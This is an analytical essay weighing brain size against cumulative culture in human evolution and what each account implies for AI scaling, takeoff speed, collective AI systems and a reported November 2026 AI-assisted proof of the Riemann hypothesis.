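Stone tools, however, give only the latest date by which cumulative culture could have begun. Wood and hide usually rot, and a skill can be worth learning from others even if a clever individual could reinvent it. Key describes flaked stone tools from 3.3 million years ago and hand-axes from about 1.8 million years ago, which take long practice to make. In one experiment he cites, people learned toolmaking better when somebody taught them, especially in words. He suggests that better tools may have brought in richer food, which allowed a smaller gut and freed energy for a larger brain, which could then manage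 more complex foraging. He thinks genes and culture have shaped each other for much longer than two million years.

In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in the dates of early African toolmaking sites long enough to suggest that people had ever lost the knowledge. Unbroken teaching would leave such a record, but so would a technique simple enough for people to keep reinventing. The early tools therefore support the broad idea that brains grew because there was more to learn, but they are much weaker evidence that runaway cumulative culture drove the first half of the growth.

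The later growth fits a runaway loop better. Brains grew largely in step with bodies until about 500,000 years ago, then more independently, at roughly the time complex tools appeared. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found that brains grew mainly within species, and faster in more recent lineages. An accelerating loop would produce this pattern, whichever account of the extra brain is right.

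Two other results pose problems for both sides. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, describe the growth in brain size as irregular and occurring separately in at least three lineages of *Homo*. They argue that because it was irregular, social interactions didn't drive it. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* compared six models of evolution with changes in skull shape and found that random drift and long periods of stability fitted best. If that is right, neither culture nor the general usefulness of intelligence pushed steadily towards bigger brains. But the analysis had only eight fossil groups, which is few for detecting weak or intermittent selection.

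### A doubled brain and a tripled one

Shulman and Henrich cite almost the same correlation between brain size and test scores among living people. Shulman's figure of 0.25 to 0.3 comes from large brain-scan studies. Henrich gave 0.24 and called it "not very big". A correlation of 0.25 means that brain size accounts for about 6% of the differences in scores (0.25 squared). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score a quarter of a standard deviation higher, or about 4 IQ points.

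Shulman's estimate for a doubled brain uses this figure. One standard deviation of brain size is about 10% of the average. He took a doubling to be about eight standard deviations, and 8 × 0.25 gives two standard deviations of ability, or 30 IQ points. The result depends on how one extrapolates from 10% to larger differences, and the choice of method matters more for a tripled brain, roughly the step from chimpanzee to human.

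| Assumption | Doubled brain | Tripled brain |
|---|---|---|
| Each standard deviation adds 10% of the average brain | 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 SD of ability | 20 × 0.25 = 5 SD |
| Each standard deviation multiplies brain size by 1.1 | 7.3 × 0.25 = 1.8 SD | 11.5 × 0.25 = 2.9 SD |

One can also apply the calculation in reverse, to a person with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's, a third of the human average. On the first assumption, that brain would be 6.7 standard deviations below average in size, which would lower ability by 1.7 standard deviations, to an IQ of about 75. On the second, ability would fall by 2.9 standard deviations, to an IQ of about 57. Most people with an IQ in the fifties can hold a conversation, which no chimpanzee can do. Either something besides brain size separates the two species, or one can't extend the correlation to brains this small.

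There are good reasons to doubt that one can. Hardly any healthy adult's brain is more than 30% above or below the average, so nobody has data on anything close to a doubling in size. People also differ in many other ways that affect their scores, including harmful mutations, attention, curiosity and the length of childhood, all of which Shulman lists. These differences keep the correlation low even if size matters a great deal between species. Brain size also predicts neuron number well across primate species but poorly in some human samples, such as Lent's nine brains.

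The most important reason is that people who take the same test share most of their culture. A man with a slightly larger brain has the same teachers and books as his neighbour. If a whole population had larger brains for thousands of generations, it might build up more knowledge for everyone to learn. The correlation compares neighbours, so it would miss this gain, which comes from the loop that Shulman and Henrich both describe.

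Henrich also objects that IQ tests measure skills suited to modern institutions, whereas herders in northern Namibia need above all to find their way across open country. He told Patel that scores rose so much during the twentieth century that, by today's standards, the average in 1900 was about 70. That gain of 30 points is as much as Shulman expects from doubling the brain, and it happened without any comparable growth in brains. The two gains may differ in kind, since practice with abstract puzzles can raise scores without making people better at everything. Even so, upbringing had a large effect on the measure Shulman uses.

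Shulman wanted to show only why brains had stopped growing, not to explain the whole gap between humans and chimpanzees. His estimate is good enough for that, because it concerns people who already have culture. The low correlation also doesn't show that brain size mattered little in the evolution of apes. Henrich himself told Patel that primates with larger brains are usually better at solving problems.

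### Neanderthals

Henrich's favourite example of success without larger brains is the spread of *Homo sapiens* across Eurasia about 70,000 years ago. Neanderthals had larger brains, he told Patel, so the people who replaced them may have been less able as individuals. Ancient DNA shows no obvious major genetic change that would explain the expansion, and it suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups. The newcomers had a larger population and perhaps bows and arrows. Henrich compares them with the Inuit, who spread from Alaska to Greenland with bows, dog sleds and boats and wiped out the Dorset people, whose technology had declined as their communities lost contact with one another.

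Neanderthals had larger brains than people today, but their brains were about the same size as those of *Homo sapiens* of their own time. *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) gives an average of 1,459 cc for 14 Neanderthals and 1,458 cc for 136 *Homo sapiens* from before 11,700 years ago.

The two brains also differed in shape, and researchers disagree about whether this mattered. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy*, which relied on only four Neanderthal skulls, found that Neanderthals had relatively smaller cerebellar hemispheres. In living people, larger ones are associated with better language processing and working memory. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) used what is known about living people to predict that such anatomical differences would produce a gap in ability of at most 0.14 standard deviations,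 or about 2 IQ points. They compared only Chinese and American brains, as Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* notes, and they had to assume that the link between anatomy and ability was the same in Neanderthals.

Brain size therefore can't explain why modern humans replaced Neanderthals, but the size and connectedness of their populations might. This supports Henrich's collective brain hypothesis but does little to weaken Shulman's argument. He also expects larger, connected populations to pull ahead, and his claim is about the difference between humans and other apes, with Neanderthals counted as humans.

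*Homo floresiensis* is harder to fit in. This species stood about a metre tall and lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago. Its brain was about 430 cc, as small as a great ape's, yet *Variation and convergence* credits it with sophisticated tools. A small brain could evidently sustain a toolmaking tradition that no living ape has, which suggests that wiring or techniques passed down between generations can make up for a lack of size, at least up to the level of stone tools.

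### Have human brains shrunk?

Henrich also told Patel that human brains have been getting smaller for 10,000 years, so "we've actually been getting dumber". He attributes this to specialisation. Once people can trade and rely on experts, each person needs to know less and can manage with a smaller brain. He points to ants, whose individual brains shrink when a colony divides its labour.

DeSilva and colleagues (2021) had made a similar argument. They assembled 987 skulls, from apes that lived nearly ten million years ago to recent humans, and looked for when the trend in brain size changed. They found that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago and suggested that this was because people had come to store knowledge in the group.

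Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) pointed out in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* that the sample was badly unbalanced. Of the 987 skulls, 578 came from the most recent 100 years, and only 23 dated from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, the period that mattered most. Many of the recent skulls came from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had never switched to farming, the change that was supposed to explain the decline. They repeated the analysis after averaging the human skulls within each century, so that the recent ones no longer dominated. The decline disappeared, and they concluded that brain size had been stable for 300,000 years.

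DeSilva's team replied in *Human brains have shrunk* that averaging gives a single old skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones. They replaced a disputed collection of skulls, added others from the period with few skulls, and compared the earliest and latest parts of the record. The average fell from 1,458 cc before 11,700 years ago to 1,304 cc in recent people. A separate set of 5,288 recent skulls averages 1,349 cc, which still leaves a drop of about 7%. The team also cited almost 90 years of earlier studies, from several continents, that found a decrease.

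DeSilva's team has the stronger argument on whether brains shrank. Failing to find a turning point in a sparse series of averages isn't good evidence that brain size stayed the same. Fossil skulls aren't a random sample of past people, so the size of the drop is less certain, and the evidence for dating it to 3,000 years ago remains weak. Jeff Stibel, who compared brain sizes with climate records, puts the start at roughly 15,000 years ago, according to PsyPost's *New research links climate change to shrinking brain size in modern humans*.

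Concluding that people became "dumber" takes a further inference, because nobody can count the neurons a skull once held. If Shulman's correlation applies, a brain 10% smaller would lower IQ by about 4 points. Over the same 10,000 years people invented farming, writing and science, so technology didn't need ever larger brains once culture was accumulating. This is good evidence for Henrich's view of recent history, but it can't show that the earlier tripling of brain size was unnecessary.

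The cause of the shrinkage is unsettled. Stibel attributes it to a warming climate. Human bodies also became smaller, as did the brains of cattle, horses, pigs and other domestic animals, and reliance on experts can't explain the decline in animals. Shulman's account also allows for a decline: if the benefits and drawbacks of a large brain were nearly equal, a little more disease or hunger could have favored smaller brains. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need the well-dated skulls from many regions that Villmoare and Grabowski asked for, since farming began at a different time in each region.

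## What each account implies for scaling AI

The case for scaling AI could hold even if human capability comes mostly from culture. There are three separate questions here: how much human brains differ from other apes' brains, how much that difference matters, and how much AI needs a new architecture (a new arrangement of a network's parts). AI developers may have to invent an equivalent if the human brain contains an elaborate mechanism that other apes lack. But if a fairly ordinary primate brain became capable by learning from other people, developers need a general learner and plenty of useful material for it to learn from. Henrich's account can therefore be as favourable to scaling as Shulman's on the question of architecture.

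However, learning from others may itself require a specialized mechanism. Two-year-old children are already better at it than apes, and natural selection may have produced a specific adaptation for it. Training gives language models part of this ability, because they learn to predict the next word that a person wrote, which is a kind of copying.

### Culture as training data

A child learns a condensed version of what earlier generations discovered, so the amount available to learn grows with the number of people who have contributed. In machine-learning terms, humans got a much better training set along with a larger model.

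In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope estimated how much faster human culture changes than genes. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the species' genes once. In most animals, everything the brain learned is lost at death. If humans pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, culture still changes roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate treats one adjustment in a brain as equal to one round of natural selection, which nobody can really measure. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still change about 100 times faster.

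Language models receive much of the written record in training, so for them scale and culture work together. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers increase model size and training data in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute allows a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). Some of the gain that people attribute to scale therefore comes from the additional text.

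Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. That is good evidence for steady returns to scale, but all of those models learned from human writing, so their results can't show what a large network would achieve without it.

The supply of human writing is also finite. This should worry developers more on Henrich's account than on Shulman's, since a model trained on all of it has only caught up with human culture and must then add to it. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, another posting of Pope's essay, similarly argues that repeating the same training data soon stops helping, so a sudden advance might come when somebody gets a language model to keep learning by itself. The precedent for this is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against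 itself. It needed no human games, only the rules and a way to tell who had won, so a system can do without culture in a narrow field with perfect feedback.

### A jump that may happen only once

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that the leap from ape to human is weak evidence about how suddenly AI will improve. Richard Ngo quotes the argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). Christiano reasoned that evolution hadn't selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science or accumulate culture, so fairly simple changes might have made them much better at both. Evolution lacks foresight and acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on what they know. Once those abilities began to matter, they improved very fast. AI developers aim for useful abilities from the start, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to rise more steadily.

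Pope reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture let them pass on learning that would otherwise have been lost at death. AI developers have no such bottleneck, since they already put most of their compute into one large training run instead of millions of tiny ones that they then delete. Pope doubts that AI research has an untapped gain of that size, a factor of about a billion.

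If the cultural account is right, we should not expect tripling a model's size to repeat what happened when the human brain tripled. Our ancestors went from having almost no accumulated culture to having a great deal, whereas a language model starts with a great deal. Shulman's argument would lose its most dramatic illustration but keep its main claim, which requires only that larger models bring steady gains.

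Ngo isn't convinced that the jump was a one-off, partly because a small gain in copying accuracy can make a skill last much longer. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, it takes an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts for somebody to get it wrong. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in general ability could therefore suddenly make culture far more valuable, and AI might have thresholds of its own. Ngo also points out that researchers overlook things, as when AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* criticised them. Probably nobody looking at chimpanzees would have predicted how much cultural learning could bring.

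Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement. For Christiano's argument to hold, both claims must be true. If they are independent, the chance of that is 15%, although Ngo offered the numbers as rough guesses and still called the argument plausible. The claim about developers is the more doubtful one. Developers choose the goal and the training method, but the training process determines the details, and they may not recognise a missing ability until it appears.

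Pope allows for two other ways that AI progress could speed up abruptly: AI systems could do AI research or gather their own training data. Either would be a new feedback loop, which developers can study in current systems without relying on evidence from ape evolution.

### AI copies as a collective brain

Henrich's theory suggests that AI could also grow more capable by having more systems and connecting them to each other. Patel raised this idea with him in 2025. Developers can copy everything an AI system knows, whereas people have to teach each child from the beginning. Billions of copies might exchange what they learn directly, without reducing it to words. Patel suggested that humans would look like the isolated Tasmanians to such a population. He also imagined a company copying its best engineering team a thousand times and setting the copies to work on different problems.

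Henrich found this interesting and saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain", but said he had no strong opinions about it. His worries came from the history of invention:

- Developers may run out of training data.
- Many innovations began as copying errors, which exact copying would remove.
- Chance meetings matter. He cited research that used mobile phone data to show that Silicon Valley companies cite each other's patents more when their employees visit the same coffee shops.
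- Wars, pandemics and bad weather push human groups into trying new things, and a uniform AI population might lack such shocks.
- A team copied exactly might stop working well ten years later, when everything around it has changed.

Patel replied that language models already make many mistakes, and Henrich agreed that there might be a way to use them. He also thought that developers could deal with too much uniformity by running many different variants.

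Henrich's Tasmanian model, Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N), can be applied to AI, though he did not do so himself. Exact copying cuts the loss α to zero. But if the copies all behave identically, the spread β is zero too, and average skill never improves however many copies there are. If the copies instead vary a tenth as much as the human learners in the earlier example, β is 0.1 rather than 1, and the skill of 4,000 copies rises by 0.89 per round. That is about the same as the 0.87 for 4,000 people, who copy badly but vary more. Increasing the number of copies a thousandfold raises the gain only to 1.58. In this model, greater variety improves skill more than greater numbers do, which supports Henrich's concern about uniformity.

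The model also depends on learners being able to tell who is most skilled. That is easy when a computer can check the answer, but much harder for the inventions that interest Henrich most, such as religious and family rules that helped large groups cooperate. He argues that one branch of Christianity broke European kin groups into small monogamous households, with effects that took centuries to appear, and he doubted that an AI would have thought of doing this. A thousand copies of an AI could propose many family systems in an afternoon, but they would have no quick way to find out which one worked.

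Henrich said that for now he was most interested in using AI to help groups of people solve problems, because people have things they care about and want to invent.

### Is the power in the model or in the culture?

Some researchers go further than Henrich and argue that language models are themselves a form of culture. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare them to writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants. Farrell and colleagues say that scaling won't turn such a system into an intelligent agent, which forms new beliefs and goals by testing them against the world. They also expect models to do best in situations that are common in their training data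 and worst in rare or new ones. Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, restated the case in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which describes language models as compressed summaries of huge bodies of text, with further training to make them more useful.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should ask how much power a technology gives, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, instead of ranking minds by intelligence. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but have vastly more power because of better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another such tool, so they think the right comparison is between AI alone and people using AI.

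The history Narayanan and Kapoor cite is sound, but it compares humans with other humans. A chimpanzee given a library and a laboratory would gain almost nothing from them, so how much a tool adds depends on who uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. The disagreement is therefore about how many activities are like chess, and they predict that relatively few are. In particular, they expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

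*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, which would make present limits irrelevant. *AI as Normal Technology* had anticipated this argument, observing that AI development already relies heavily on AI and predicting that AI's share of the work will rise gradually. Neither side needs the ape comparison, and evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research would do more to settle the matter than more neuron counts.

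### What the proofs of November 2026 show

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Kai Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it with other results from the same month, including combinatorial conjectures that a 16-year-old solved by running her own AI pipeline on a laptop.

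These results count against the claim that models do little more than reorganise what people have written. Nobody had written this proof, so Claude can't have retrieved it. Farrell and his colleagues could still reply that Lean guarantees the proof is correct, and that a person chose the problem. VentureBeat also stresses that human researchers set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. But in mathematics, the evidence has gone against the prediction that models would be weakest on anything entirely new.

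Alpöge's own account of the proof, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), gives some support to both explanations of human success. The proof builds on an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later. He set out to combine two different ideas from a simplified problem, and he found the right setting for them. This fits Henrich's view that invention works by recombining ideas from several sources.

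Alpöge writes that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had the same ideas in front of him and a mathematician's training, so access to the ideas can't fully explain Claude's advantage. Claude's ability to work with them also mattered, as Shulman would expect. But Claude had also read far more mathematics than any person could, so its advantage may be partly cultural.

Even the part of humans' advantage over other primates that isn't cultural may not come from brain size. Shulman's comparison with brains covers only some of the ways AI developers can improve a system.

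| Source of improvement | Nearest human counterpart | In Shulman's comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Larger brain | Yes |
| More training data | Longer childhood, with more to learn | The longer childhood only |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts | Practice with feedback | Only as extra training time |
| More computation at the time of use | Thinking for longer | No |
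| More copies working together | Larger, better-connected population | No |

Mathematics especially suits reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to extend to anything "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. If so, AI may advance fastest where feedback is quick and reliable, and more slowly at forecasting elections or designing new social institutions. Neither brain size nor inherited culture explains that pattern, though AlphaZero's success fits it well.

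A proof by a system that had both scale and the human record can't show how much each contributed. Researchers could learn more by training models of different sizes on the same text with the same practice, or by training one large model on text with the last century of mathematics removed. If that model rediscovered much of the missing mathematics, the result would strongly support Shulman's emphasis on general learning ability. If it got stuck near where the text stopped, the result would strongly support Henrich's emphasis on inherited knowledge.

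The proof also resembles Henrich's cassava recipe in that people can rely on it without understanding why it works. In *After the heroes*, Neal McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians can trust the result because Lean has checked it, which is a far better reason than custom, but they can't yet learn much from it. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants the field to give more credit for explaining proofs and less for finding them first. Until somebody explains this proof, people have gained a theorem but few of the techniques that would help them prove others.
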